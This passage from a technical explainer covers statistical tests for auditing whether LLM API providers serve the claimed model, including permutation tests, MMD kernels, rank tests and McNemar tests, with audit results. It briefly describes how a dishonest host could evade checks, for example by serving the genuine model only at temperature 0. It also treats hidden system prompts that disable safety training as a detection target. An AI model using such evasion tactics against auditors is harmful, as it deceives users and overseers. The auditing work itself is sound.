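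Helm and Priebe then computed one difference per wording and flipped the signs of those differences. With 50 shoppers, the false-positive rate fell to between 2% and 8%, which is compatible with 5% given that each figure comes from 200 resampled surveys. They also found that, for the same total number of answers, adding wordings helps more than repeating answers. For one model with ten shoppers, 5 wordings with 20 answers each detected a real preference 18% of the time, while 20 wordings with 5 answers each detected it 49% of the time. Five differences have only 32 sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. A test that counts every pattern therefore needs at least six wordings, or six prompts, to reject at the 5% level.

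### Prompts chosen after seeing the answers

A tester who looks at the outputs before deciding which prompts to include also breaks exchangeability. For example, the tester might test each of 20 prompts separately and report only the one with the smallest p-value. If the model hasn't changed and the tests are independent, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability that at least one rejects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

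Selecting prompts by the baseline's answers alone can make an unchanged model appear to have gotten worse, and this mistake is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer runs 100 questions, each of which the model has an 80% chance of getting right, and keeps the 80 or so it got right as a regression test, so the stored baseline has a perfect score. The same model, run again on those questions, will get about 64 of 80 right, and a comparison with the stored answers gives a p-value below 0.0001. The developer can avoid this by using one set of outputs to choose the prompts and then collecting new outputs from both models for the comparison. The result then applies to the chosen prompts.

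### The same-model comparison

A tester can't foresee every such problem, so the practical check is to run the whole test on two samples from the unchanged baseline, as Richter and colleagues did. The share of rejections over many repetitions estimates the real false-positive rate.

Two samples from the same model can check the test only if they differ in every other way that the real samples will. If the real test will compare stored outputs from March with new ones from September, two samples collected on the same afternoon don't check it. Splitting one sample at random is worse, because it makes the labels exchangeable by construction, so a permutation test will pass this check however much the outputs vary between hosts or dates.

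Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 such comparisons for each of five open models, drawing both samples from one pool of 10,000 outputs per prompt. They mixed unrelated requests into every batch to imitate real server traffic. This measures the noise from traffic, but not from a change of date or host. On live endpoints they therefore compared neighbouring 24-hour windows and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level and also large in absolute terms. They had no confirmed cases to check this rule against, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

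Karvonen and colleagues defined normal variation by pooling unchanged runs from several GPU types and configurations. Because the pool mixed hardware while each test run used a single setup, one of their measures, the average improbability of the tokens, could slightly separate runs that differed only in their random seed. This bias shows that the comparison should resemble the real test as closely as possible.

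The number of runs determines how tightly the check can bound the false-positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 24 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5% when p is 11.7%, so 24 runs without a false alarm only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 12%. The same calculation gives the other limits in this table.

| Same-model runs | False alarms | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
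|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 12% |
| 24 | 1 | 18% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 200 | 10 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6% |

A test with a false-positive rate of 5% will usually produce at least one false alarm in 59 runs, so a tester can't count on all 59 being clean. A tester needs about 380 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 8% from one of 5%. Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar for each audit of a commercial endpoint in 2024, and at that price 380 runs would cost less than $400. Each run needs fresh outputs, because runs that reuse the same answers are not independent.

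### Sharing the random seed

Most of the variation between answers comes from random sampling, which the tester can remove in some setups by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens. In the common method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. Two copies of a model with the same seed add the same random numbers, so they pick the same token unless a small numerical difference changes the ranking.

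Karvonen and colleagues used this to check a host. The host generates text with an agreed seed, and the verifier runs that text through a trusted copy of the model to find which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If the tokens match, the score for that position is zero. Otherwise the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum. In unchanged runs on the same serving software, 97% to nearly 100% of tokens matched, compared with 92% to 93% when the host's copy used 4-bit numbers. With a different seed, 76% to 85% still matched, because much of any text is predictable.

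Averaged over 300 tokens, the score ranked a 4-bit run as more suspicious than an unchanged one over 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model that was noisy across GPU types, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was barely detectable even with 10,000 tokens. The average improbability of the tokens, which needs no shared seed, did detect this change, but it needs about five to ten times as much data as the score does to detect some others, such as compression. A host can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value.

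Karvonen and colleagues limit false positives by setting the threshold from the scores of unchanged runs instead of relying on exchangeability, so the false-positive rate holds only for hosts whose harmless variation resembles those runs. A developer who has both models can keep the exact guarantee by using the same prompt and seed for both answers in each pair and swapping labels only within pairs, because the two answers are no longer independent.

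Outsiders can seldom use shared seeds, because they need the model's weights, the host's exact sampling procedure, and a way to set the seed. Needing the weights rules out closed models. At temperature 0 there is no sampling and the seed doesn't matter, so Karvonen and colleagues could check the five public Llama hosts. A dishonest host could pass that check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0.

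## Testing whole answers with a sample of fixed size

Fisher's exact test worked on the toxicity example because a classifier had reduced each answer to one of two labels. A tester who wants to know whether the outputs are equal has no such labels, and counting identical texts rarely helps because two long answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the answers are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that Arthur Gretton and colleagues built into a two-sample test in 2012.

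### A distance built from similarities

The tester first picks a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that returns a number for how similar two texts are. Behind every kernel is a list of numbers φ(y) that describes each text, and k(y, y′) is the product of the two lists, φ(y) · φ(y′). The squared distance between the models is then

MMD² = (average similarity of two baseline answers) + (average similarity of two modified answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a baseline answer and a modified answer).

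If the models have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. In general, the result equals the squared distance between the average of φ over the baseline's answers and its average over the modified model's answers, so it can't be negative. Gao and colleagues report this squared value, and the figures below are squared values too.

With n answers y₁, …, yₙ from the baseline and n answers z₁, …, zₙ from the modified model, the estimate is

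1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − 2/n² · Σ k(yᵢ, zⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. Every text is perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would make each pile look more uniform than it is. Without them the estimate is unbiased, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) notes, though a small sample can push it below zero. When there are several prompts, Gao and colleagues set the similarity of answers to different prompts to zero, so that only answers to the same prompt count.

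Here is the whole calculation for one prompt, "Can I take these two medicines together?", with three answers from each model.

| | Baseline model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Ask your doctor first | Yes that is fine |
| Second answer | Ask your pharmacist first | Yes that is safe |
| Third answer | Ask a doctor first | Ask your doctor first |

Let the similarity of two answers be the share of the four positions at which they have the same word. The baseline's three pairs score 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, an average of 0.667. The modified model's three pairs score 3/4, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each model, only the three that include the modified model's last answer score above zero (1, 3/4 and 3/4), so the average over all nine is 0.278. The estimate is 0.667 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.278 = 0.361.

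To judge whether 0.361 is large, the tester recalculates the estimate for each of the 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. The estimate is −0.333 in 12 of the splits, 0.361 in four and 0.639 in four, so the average is zero. Eight of the 20 splits give 0.361 or more, so the p-value is 40%.

Three answers per model can never lead to a rejection at the 5% level. If the modified model's third answer had been "Yes this is fine", no baseline word would have matched a modified word in the same position, and the estimate would have been 1.333. But swapping the two piles gives the same value, so the p-value would still have been 2/20, or 10%. With four answers per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. Helm and Priebe's test used only five wordings, so it also had few possible p-values and rejected slightly less often than alpha allowed.

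### Exact match, shared substrings and Hamming similarity

Gao and colleagues compared three kernels. The exact-match kernel gives 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of consecutive tokens that two texts share. The Hamming kernel, used in the example, counts the positions where two texts have the same token.

The first two are universal, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A tester with enough data will therefore detect any difference at all. The Hamming kernel lacks this property. Its MMD² works out as

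Σ over positions i and tokens v of (P(yᵢ = v) − Q(yᵢ = v))²,

so it registers only how often each token appears at each position, and ignores how tokens go together. Suppose someone has eaten a strange mushroom. The baseline answers "Poisonous, call" half the time and "Harmless, wait" the other half, while the modified model answers "Poisonous, wait" and "Harmless, call". Each word is as frequent in its position as before. The Hamming distance is zero, and no number of answers will reveal a change that could kill someone.

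Yet the Hamming kernel did best in most of the experiments. On one set of Wikipedia prompts in five languages, it detected a watermarked model (one whose token choices carry a hidden statistical signature) 100% of the time, a 4-bit copy 93% of the time and an 8-bit copy 79% of the time. The exact-match kernel detected them 4%, 5% and 4% of the time respectively, about as often as a test that rejects at random.

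The exact-match kernel needs duplicate answers. In the medicines example, the only identical pair crosses between the two piles, so this kernel gives an estimate of −0.222, the lowest value possible there, and a p-value of 100%. A sample of 250 answers of 50 tokens each may contain no duplicates, but it is enough to estimate roughly how often common tokens appear at each position, and the usual alterations shift those frequencies. The all-substrings kernel also performed well on long answers, but it needed more samples than the Hamming kernel and was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues cut its trials from 100 to 20. A kernel based on edit distance, the number of single changes needed to turn one text into another, caught those three alterations of Llama 3 8B only 14% to 16% of the time.

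The exact-match kernel suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) records which of a few tools a model chooses, so the MMD² is the squared distance between two lists of frequencies, and a large enough sample will reveal any difference between them. Distances from different kernels are on different scales, so the tester can't choose a kernel by picking the one that gives the largest distance. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) instead compares kernels by the power of the resulting permutation tests.

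### Why shuffling keeps the false-positive rate at alpha

The permutation test's guarantee has a short proof. Let T be any statistic, and let M be the number of ways to arrange the pooled answers into two labelled piles. The p-value of an arrangement is the share of all M arrangements whose T is at least as large as its own.

1. Fix the pooled answers and forget which model gave which. If the null hypothesis is true and the data are exchangeable, each of the M arrangements is equally likely to be the real one.
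2. Call an arrangement extreme if its p-value is at most alpha, which means that at most αM arrangements, itself included, have a T at least as large. Take the extreme arrangement with the smallest T. Every extreme arrangement has a T at least that large, so there are at most αM of them.
3. The probability that the real arrangement is extreme is therefore at most αM/M = α. This holds for every possible pool of answers, so it holds overall.

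The argument doesn't depend on the sample size, the length of the answers or the choice of kernel. A poor kernel reduces the test's power but can't raise its false-positive rate. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) relies on this for image data, with a statistic computed by neural networks. The test keeps its false-positive bound even if the networks have learned badly.

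*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) shows that the shuffles should form a group for the proof to hold. This means that doing one shuffle after another must give a shuffle that is also in the set, and each shuffle must have an opposite in the set that undoes it. The real arrangement is then compared in the same way as any other arrangement would have been in its place. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers from both original piles into each new one. These do not form a group and produce too many false positives, even though they look fair.

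### Counting the real arrangement

With ten answers from each model there are already 184,756 arrangements, so in practice the tester draws B random shuffles. Let b be the number of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The valid p-value is

(1 + b)/(B + 1).

The added 1s count the real arrangement. If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement and the B shuffled ones are interchangeable, so the real one is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% of places.

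Many programs report b/B instead, which can raise the false-positive rate above α. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the actual rate, ignoring ties, as (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At α = 0.05, that is 5.1% with 1,000 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 9.5% with 20.

The error matters more at strict levels, because b/B can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and those 30 pass any correction for multiple testing. Gao and colleagues' procedure uses b/B. This makes little difference with their 1,000 simulations, but with 100 shuffles at a level of 0.3%, the true false-positive rate is about 1%.

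In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew many fresh pairs of samples from the baseline instead of shuffling. They calculated the distance for each pair to see how large it gets when nothing has changed. This requires a baseline that the tester can query cheaply. Shuffling reuses the answers already collected, and it gave similar power in a smaller check.

### Shuffling within each prompt

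If the tester draws a new prompt at random for every answer, all the prompt–answer pairs are interchangeable and any shuffle is allowed. Most testers instead fix a list of prompts and collect, say, 50 answers per prompt from each model. Shuffling across prompts can then create groups that this design could never produce, such as one with 60 answers to the first prompt and another with 40.

Shuffling answers across prompts usually lowers the test's power. Suppose half of 20 prompts draw toxic answers 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the statistic is the difference in the overall share of toxic answers. If the model hasn't changed and each version gives 50 answers per prompt, this difference has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Shuffling everything together ignores the fact that each prompt gets a fixed number of answers and gives a standard error of 2.2 points,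 so the test rejects only when the difference exceeds 4.4 points. It would catch a real increase of 3 points about 8% of the time, compared with 87% if the tester shuffles only within prompts.

It can also cause false alarms. If failed requests leave the baseline with more answers to the harmless prompts and the modified model with more answers to the risky ones, the modified model will look more toxic even if the two models are identical. Under the null hypothesis, answers to the same prompt are interchangeable, however many each model gave. Shuffles that move labels only within prompts also form a group, so the proof above covers them. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, uses such a shuffle, exchanging the models' names only within each cell of its design.

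### Compressed, fine-tuned and swapped models

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia paragraph in one of five languages, and asked for a continuation of at most 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers, from each model and tested at alpha = 0.05. Each test compared a model at full 32-bit precision with an altered version of it. Across the alterations, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

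The median hides large differences. The table gives the share of tests that rejected, for six of the models.

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

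The last column compares each model with itself, and its false-positive rate matches the guaranteed 5% to within the experiment's error of about one percentage point. The test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copy of Gemma.

Power also depends on the prompts. The test detected an 8-bit copy 11% of the time when all the openings were in English, and every time when they were all in French or all in Spanish. Using more prompts with the same number of answers per prompt increased power.

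The test was much weaker against 16-bit copies, where the blind spot of the Hamming kernel appears to matter in practice. As the sample grew, the other tests' power to detect this change rose to 100%, while the Hamming test's power rose slowly. This weakness is convenient for a tester who regards 16-bit precision as harmless.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test had more than 50% power, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia paragraphs.

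All these results come from comparing tokens. Commercial services often return plain text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so an outsider usually has to compare characters. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters reduced power from 100% to 62% for the watermark, from 93% to 38% for the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% for the 8-bit copy. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised all three to at least 96%.

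Even when it compared characters and had only ten answers per prompt, the test always detected a swap for a model from another family. But it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They set alpha at 0.01, accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as genuine, and repeated each test on ten samples, failing an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected. They tested the smaller models on the openings of Wikipedia articles, programming problems and general instructions, and the larger ones only on Wikipedia.

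Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. These results describe 2024, and the companies have had more than two years since then to change their systems. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

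A failure did not always mean a worse model. Fireworks' copy of Llama 3.1 8B failed the test but solved 68% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference and 6% for Perplexity's copy. Across providers and altered copies, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap between two versions, and it did not show which was better.

Passing the audit was weak evidence too. Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on copies they had altered themselves. It detected every 4-bit copy, but it never detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B and detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed could therefore have been running 8-bit copies.

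The audit's measured false-positive rate was zero for seven of eight unaltered models. It flagged the eighth, the 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, 6% of the time, although the limit was 1%. The proof guarantees the limit when the test is correct and the data are exchangeable. Comparing a model with itself is also necessary because it can reveal discrepancies like this one.

The statistic estimates a distance, so it also indicates how much a model has changed. With 100 answers per prompt, two Llama models were typically about 0.01 apart. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the reference, the same distance as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may be partly because Perplexity's answers varied less in the samples, where several continued the same passage with the same publisher and year. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the distance to trace a model's origin, ranking candidate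 parent models by how close their outputs are to the model's.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) later raised two objections to the method. Whole answers cost more to collect than the one-word answers they use, and a new system prompt or sampling setting can make an unaltered model fail the test. The second objection applies to any test of equal outputs, including theirs. In their experiments, small configuration changes led to rejections for some models.

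### Ranking answers with the baseline's own weights

A tester who has the baseline's weights can calculate the probability that the baseline would generate any given text. The MMD doesn't use these probabilities. Gao and colleagues tried some classical tests that compare the observed answers with them. The best of these tests did better than the MMD with fewer than about 1,000 answers and worse with more, probably because the tests have to ignore all the answers that didn't occur.

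Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a better use for the weights. For each of 100 prompts, they request one answer from the service under test and generate 100 answers with their own copy of the baseline. They then score all 101 answers and record the rank of the service's answer.

The score is the average log-rank of the answer's tokens. At each position in an answer, the baseline's weights give a ranking of all possible next tokens, from most to least probable. If an answer's four tokens rank first, first, third and second, the score is (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 3 + ln 2)/4 = 0.45. An answer with many tokens that are unlikely under the baseline gets a high score.

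If the service runs the baseline, its answer is one of 101 draws from the same distribution, and any of the 101 places is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues define

r = (number of baseline answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Under the null hypothesis r is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and however the scores are distributed. If the service runs a compressed copy that picks unlikely tokens too often, the values of r crowd towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures this. It sorts the n values as r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎ and calculates

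ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

which grows as the values depart from even spacing. Two different models could still produce the same distribution of scores, so this test has blind spots of its own.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 requests to the service. The rank test sent 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations once each, and the MMD test sent ten prompts ten times each. They simulated a dishonest host that sends a share of requests to the altered model, and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that rejected at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

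| Altered model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was also better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's safety training, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the other test. On programming and mathematics prompts, it did better in six of the eight cases where either test could detect anything.

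Some of this advantage comes from the design, which gave the rank test 10,000 baseline answers and the MMD test only 100. Gao and colleagues had also already found that their MMD test works better with more prompts. But in practice the tester pays for requests to the service and can generate baseline answers cheaply on their own machine. Using each prompt only once also makes the audit harder for a host to recognise than sending the same question ten times.

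Zhu and colleagues ran a third test, which used the same scores but pooled them over all prompts instead of ranking within each. It had less power than the rank test against every compressed copy, and it rejected at most 0.4% of the time when only the graphics chip had changed. Both results are what one would expect from a test that ignores differences between prompts, as in the shuffling example. When only the chip had changed, the rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, which may partly reflect real differences between the chips.

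The two main tests disagreed about one commercial service, a Mistral model on Hugging Face, where the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test 19% of the time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left and ruined the MMD test's position-by-position comparison (Hamming similarity). When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test rejected 21% of the time. The original rejections were correct because the outputs did differ, but they would have misled a tester who wanted to know whether the model was different. Anyone using Hamming similarity should look at the raw text before accusing a provider of changing the model.

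As Karvonen and colleagues note, the rank test needs the baseline's token probabilities but no shared random seed. In practice this limits the test to models with public weights, so a regulator who can only query a closed model can't use it.

### Comparing meanings

Both tests are sensitive to wording. Rauba and colleagues wanted one that is sensitive to meaning, so that the two wordings of the radiation therapy advice in their medical example would count as nearly the same answer. They use a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

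For a single prompt, they draw k answers from each model and compute the similarities between pairs of the baseline model's answers, and between the baseline model's answers and the modified model's answers. The statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarities, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Unlike the MMD, which compares only average similarities, this statistic compares their whole distributions, but it leaves out the similarities among the modified model's own answers.

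To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers and recompute all the similarities each time. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be wrong because each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities depend on one another and are not exchangeable. They use the valid formula, (1 + b)/(B + 1), so the proof above applies whatever embedding they choose.

The embedding determines what the test can detect. When Rauba and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4 on one prompt, only two, SmolLM and a Llama 3.1 model, gave significantly different answers. None of the models was GPT-4, so as an identity check the test would have failed on the others. If the tester only wants to know whether the advice has changed, the result may be correct, or the sample may have been too small. Rauba and colleagues also found that the p-values and the size of the measured differences were generally sensitive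 to the choice of embedding, and that changes were harder to detect when the prompts were long.

The procedure from Rauba and colleagues gives one p-value per prompt, so a tester with 25 prompts has 25 chances of a false alarm. They suggest dividing alpha by the number of tests. With an alpha of 0.05, the tester would then reject only when a p-value is at most 0.002. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so with fewer than 499 shuffles per prompt, the test cannot reject, however large the change.

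## Testing graded answers and single tokens

A developer who has compressed a model to save money usually cares more about whether its answers are still right than about their wording. Grading each answer as right or wrong discards most of the text, but it lets a test detect accuracy losses of less than one percentage point. An outsider who only wants to know whether the model has changed often needs only the first token of its reply to a one-letter prompt.

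### The questions on which the models disagree

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Baseline wrong | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen from 50% to 48%. If the tester treats the two scores as separate samples, their difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the one-sided p-value is 0.19. That calculation allows for one model getting harder questions than the other, which can't have happened because both models got the same questions.

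The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out a remedy in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form of it:

1. Set aside the 900 questions on which the models agree, since they add equally to both scores.
2. Count the questions that the modified model lost (b = 60) and those it gained (c = 40). If the two accuracies are equal, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Given b + c disagreements on independent questions, the number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.
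3. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads, which is the sum of C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c) for i from b to b + c.

The probability of 60 or more heads in 100 fair tosses is 0.028, so the test rejects at the 5% level. The false-positive rate is at most alpha for every possible number of disagreements, so it is at most alpha overall. The tester doesn't need to know how accurate the two models are or how often they disagree.

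The questions have to be independent. Ten versions of one puzzle can break the false-positive bound in the same way as many answers to one prompt.

Pairing helps because the standard error of the drop then depends on the share of disagreements, d. For N questions, the standard error is √(d/N) with pairing and √(2γ(1 − γ)/N) for separate samples with accuracy γ. In the example, pairing reduces it from 2.2 points to 1. Separate samples would need five times as many questions to reach 1 point.

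With only four disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, so the test needs at least five to reject. Small benchmarks produce few disagreements. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested compressed models on 67 tasks that involved using software tools in Polish. One model lost 19 tasks and gained one when going from 8 to 4 bits, which is strong evidence of a change (two-sided p < 0.0001). A 3-bit copy of the same model lost 12 and gained six, a drop of nine percentage points, but the p-value was 0.24.

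### Drops of less than one point

Out of 25,282 questions, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that used 8-bit numbers only in attention got 1,241 wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong. A fair coin tossed 2,283 times, once for each of these questions, gives at least 1,241 heads about 17 times in a million. This is the p-value of 0.000017 reported earlier for the 0.79-point drop. A test that ignored the pairing would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

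The six benchmark scores are hard to interpret one by one. The copy did worse on mathematics (448 questions lost, 347 gained) and on MMLU-Pro, a large test of general knowledge (479 lost, 393 gained). It broke even on two smaller benchmarks and gained slightly on a third. Rules of thumb don't work well either. Kübler and colleagues tried two from earlier work. One flags a copy if accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and the other if at least 5% of the questions flip. The accuracy rule misses this copy, while the flip rule flags both this copy and the fully 8-bit copy, which lost 1,095 questions and gained 1,106.

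According to the paper's abstract, the tests can confidently attribute even a 0.3% drop to real degradation. That claim depends on one result, in which a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 8-bit attention lost 453 questions and gained 395 out of 20,282, a drop of 0.29 points. The p-value was 0.025 for all questions together, and 0.046 and 0.076 for the two tests that combine the benchmarks in other ways. The study included 13 altered copies, and a tester who divided alpha by 13 would not have rejected. The evidence for the 0.79-point drop is much stronger.

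Kübler and colleagues use three tests because a loss can be spread across benchmarks or concentrated in one. In their simulations, pooling all the questions had the most power when scores fell slightly on every benchmark, and testing the largest drop had the most power when only one score fell. Fisher's method, which combines the benchmarks' separate p-values, came between them in both cases. The choice matters for the copy with 8-bit weights. It newly failed 17 of 1,192 hard science questions and newly passed four, which barely changed its overall score.

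The tests also flagged a 4-bit copy of the 70B model, whose accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same copy in another serving program, the drop was much smaller, which suggests that a bug in the first program, rather than the compression, was the main cause. The rejection was correct, but it applied to the model and the software together.

### Unchanged models as controls

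In Kübler and colleagues' four reruns of the unchanged 8B model, the smallest p-value for all questions together was 0.56.

Running the same command again changed 163 answers from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. All but three of these flips were in mathematics, where the model writes out a long solution and a single different token can change the rest. On an older type of GPU, the unchanged model's score on one benchmark rose by 0.53 points, though only four of the benchmark's 756 questions flipped.

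Four clean runs are too few to confirm a 5% limit on false positives. The coin-tossing argument supports the limit, as do simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, in which each of the three tests had a false-positive rate at or below 5%, apart from random error.

### A shorter benchmark

Removing the questions on which the models agree doesn't weaken the test. Its power depends on δ√(N/d), where δ is the drop in accuracy, N is the number of questions and d is the fraction on which the models disagree. Keeping only the disagreements changes δ to δ/d, N to Nd and d to 1, so the expression stays the same.

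The tester can't know in advance which questions will flip, but the baseline's own variability can help predict them. Kübler and colleagues ran the baseline ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, at a temperature of 0.3. They dropped the 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. They report 6,807 remaining questions, though the subtraction gives 6,428. The remaining questions accounted for 89% of the disagreements with the 8-bit attention copy and 86% of those with the 4-bit copy.

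This shortens each later test by nearly half. Choosing questions by the baseline's answers is safe here as long as the test uses new answers from both models. But the conclusion covers only the remaining questions, and the 4-bit copy disagreed with the baseline on 356 of the dropped ones. If a modified model started to fail questions the baseline always got right, most of those failures would be on questions the shorter test leaves out.

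### Partial credit and repeated runs

The coin-flip test doesn't apply directly when a benchmark gives partial credit or when a model answers each question several times, as reasoning models often do. Kübler and colleagues instead take one score difference per question and flip the signs at random, as in the earlier fix for repeated answers to the same prompts.

Converting partial credit to right or wrong reduces a test's power. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the copy with 8-bit weights scored 58.2% for overlap with the correct answers, and the baseline scored 59.2%. A sign-flip test on the score differences gave p = 0.0014. Counting scores above 0.5 as correct gave p = 0.047.

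Counting repeated answers as new questions is worse because it breaks the bound on false positives, as happened with the 20 prompts with 50 answers each. Suppose the tester runs the 1,000-question example ten times at temperature 0 and gets the same answers every time. Counting all ten runs gives 600 losses and 400 gains, and the p-value falls from 0.028 to about one in ten billion, although the tester has learned nothing new.

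OpenAI's evaluation suite for its open model gpt-oss-20b runs each question 24 times, so Kübler and colleagues averaged each question's grades before comparing runs. A second run of the unchanged model scored 0.47 points higher (p = 0.76). Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000 lowered its score by 7 points (p = 0.00001, the smallest value possible with 100,000 shuffles).

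### The log probabilities of one token

Graded tests need thousands of answers because each grade carries little information, far less than a log probability does. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. A tester who counts how often the token appears needs about 39,000 answers from each version to detect the change with 80% power. The token's log probability moves from −0.693 to −0.673, which a tester can detect from a single reply if the server's noise is small enough.

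In their work on tracking log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter return these numbers on request, for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" to each version N times, asking for one token of output and its log probabilities. In their experiments N is 10.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a reply leaves out one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
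3. Average each token's log probability over the N replies from each version.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 for the baseline and −0.53, −1.15 and −3.04 for the modified model. The statistic is the mean absolute difference, (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.04)/3 = 0.04. A permutation test shuffles whole replies between the two versions to estimate how often chance alone would give a value at least that large.

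The earlier proof covers this statistic, with two reservations. Chauvin and colleagues calculate the p-value as b/B, which is easy to correct. The harder problem is that replies collected at different times may not be exchangeable, since random sampling from the model no longer matters and the only noise left comes from the servers.

### TinyChange

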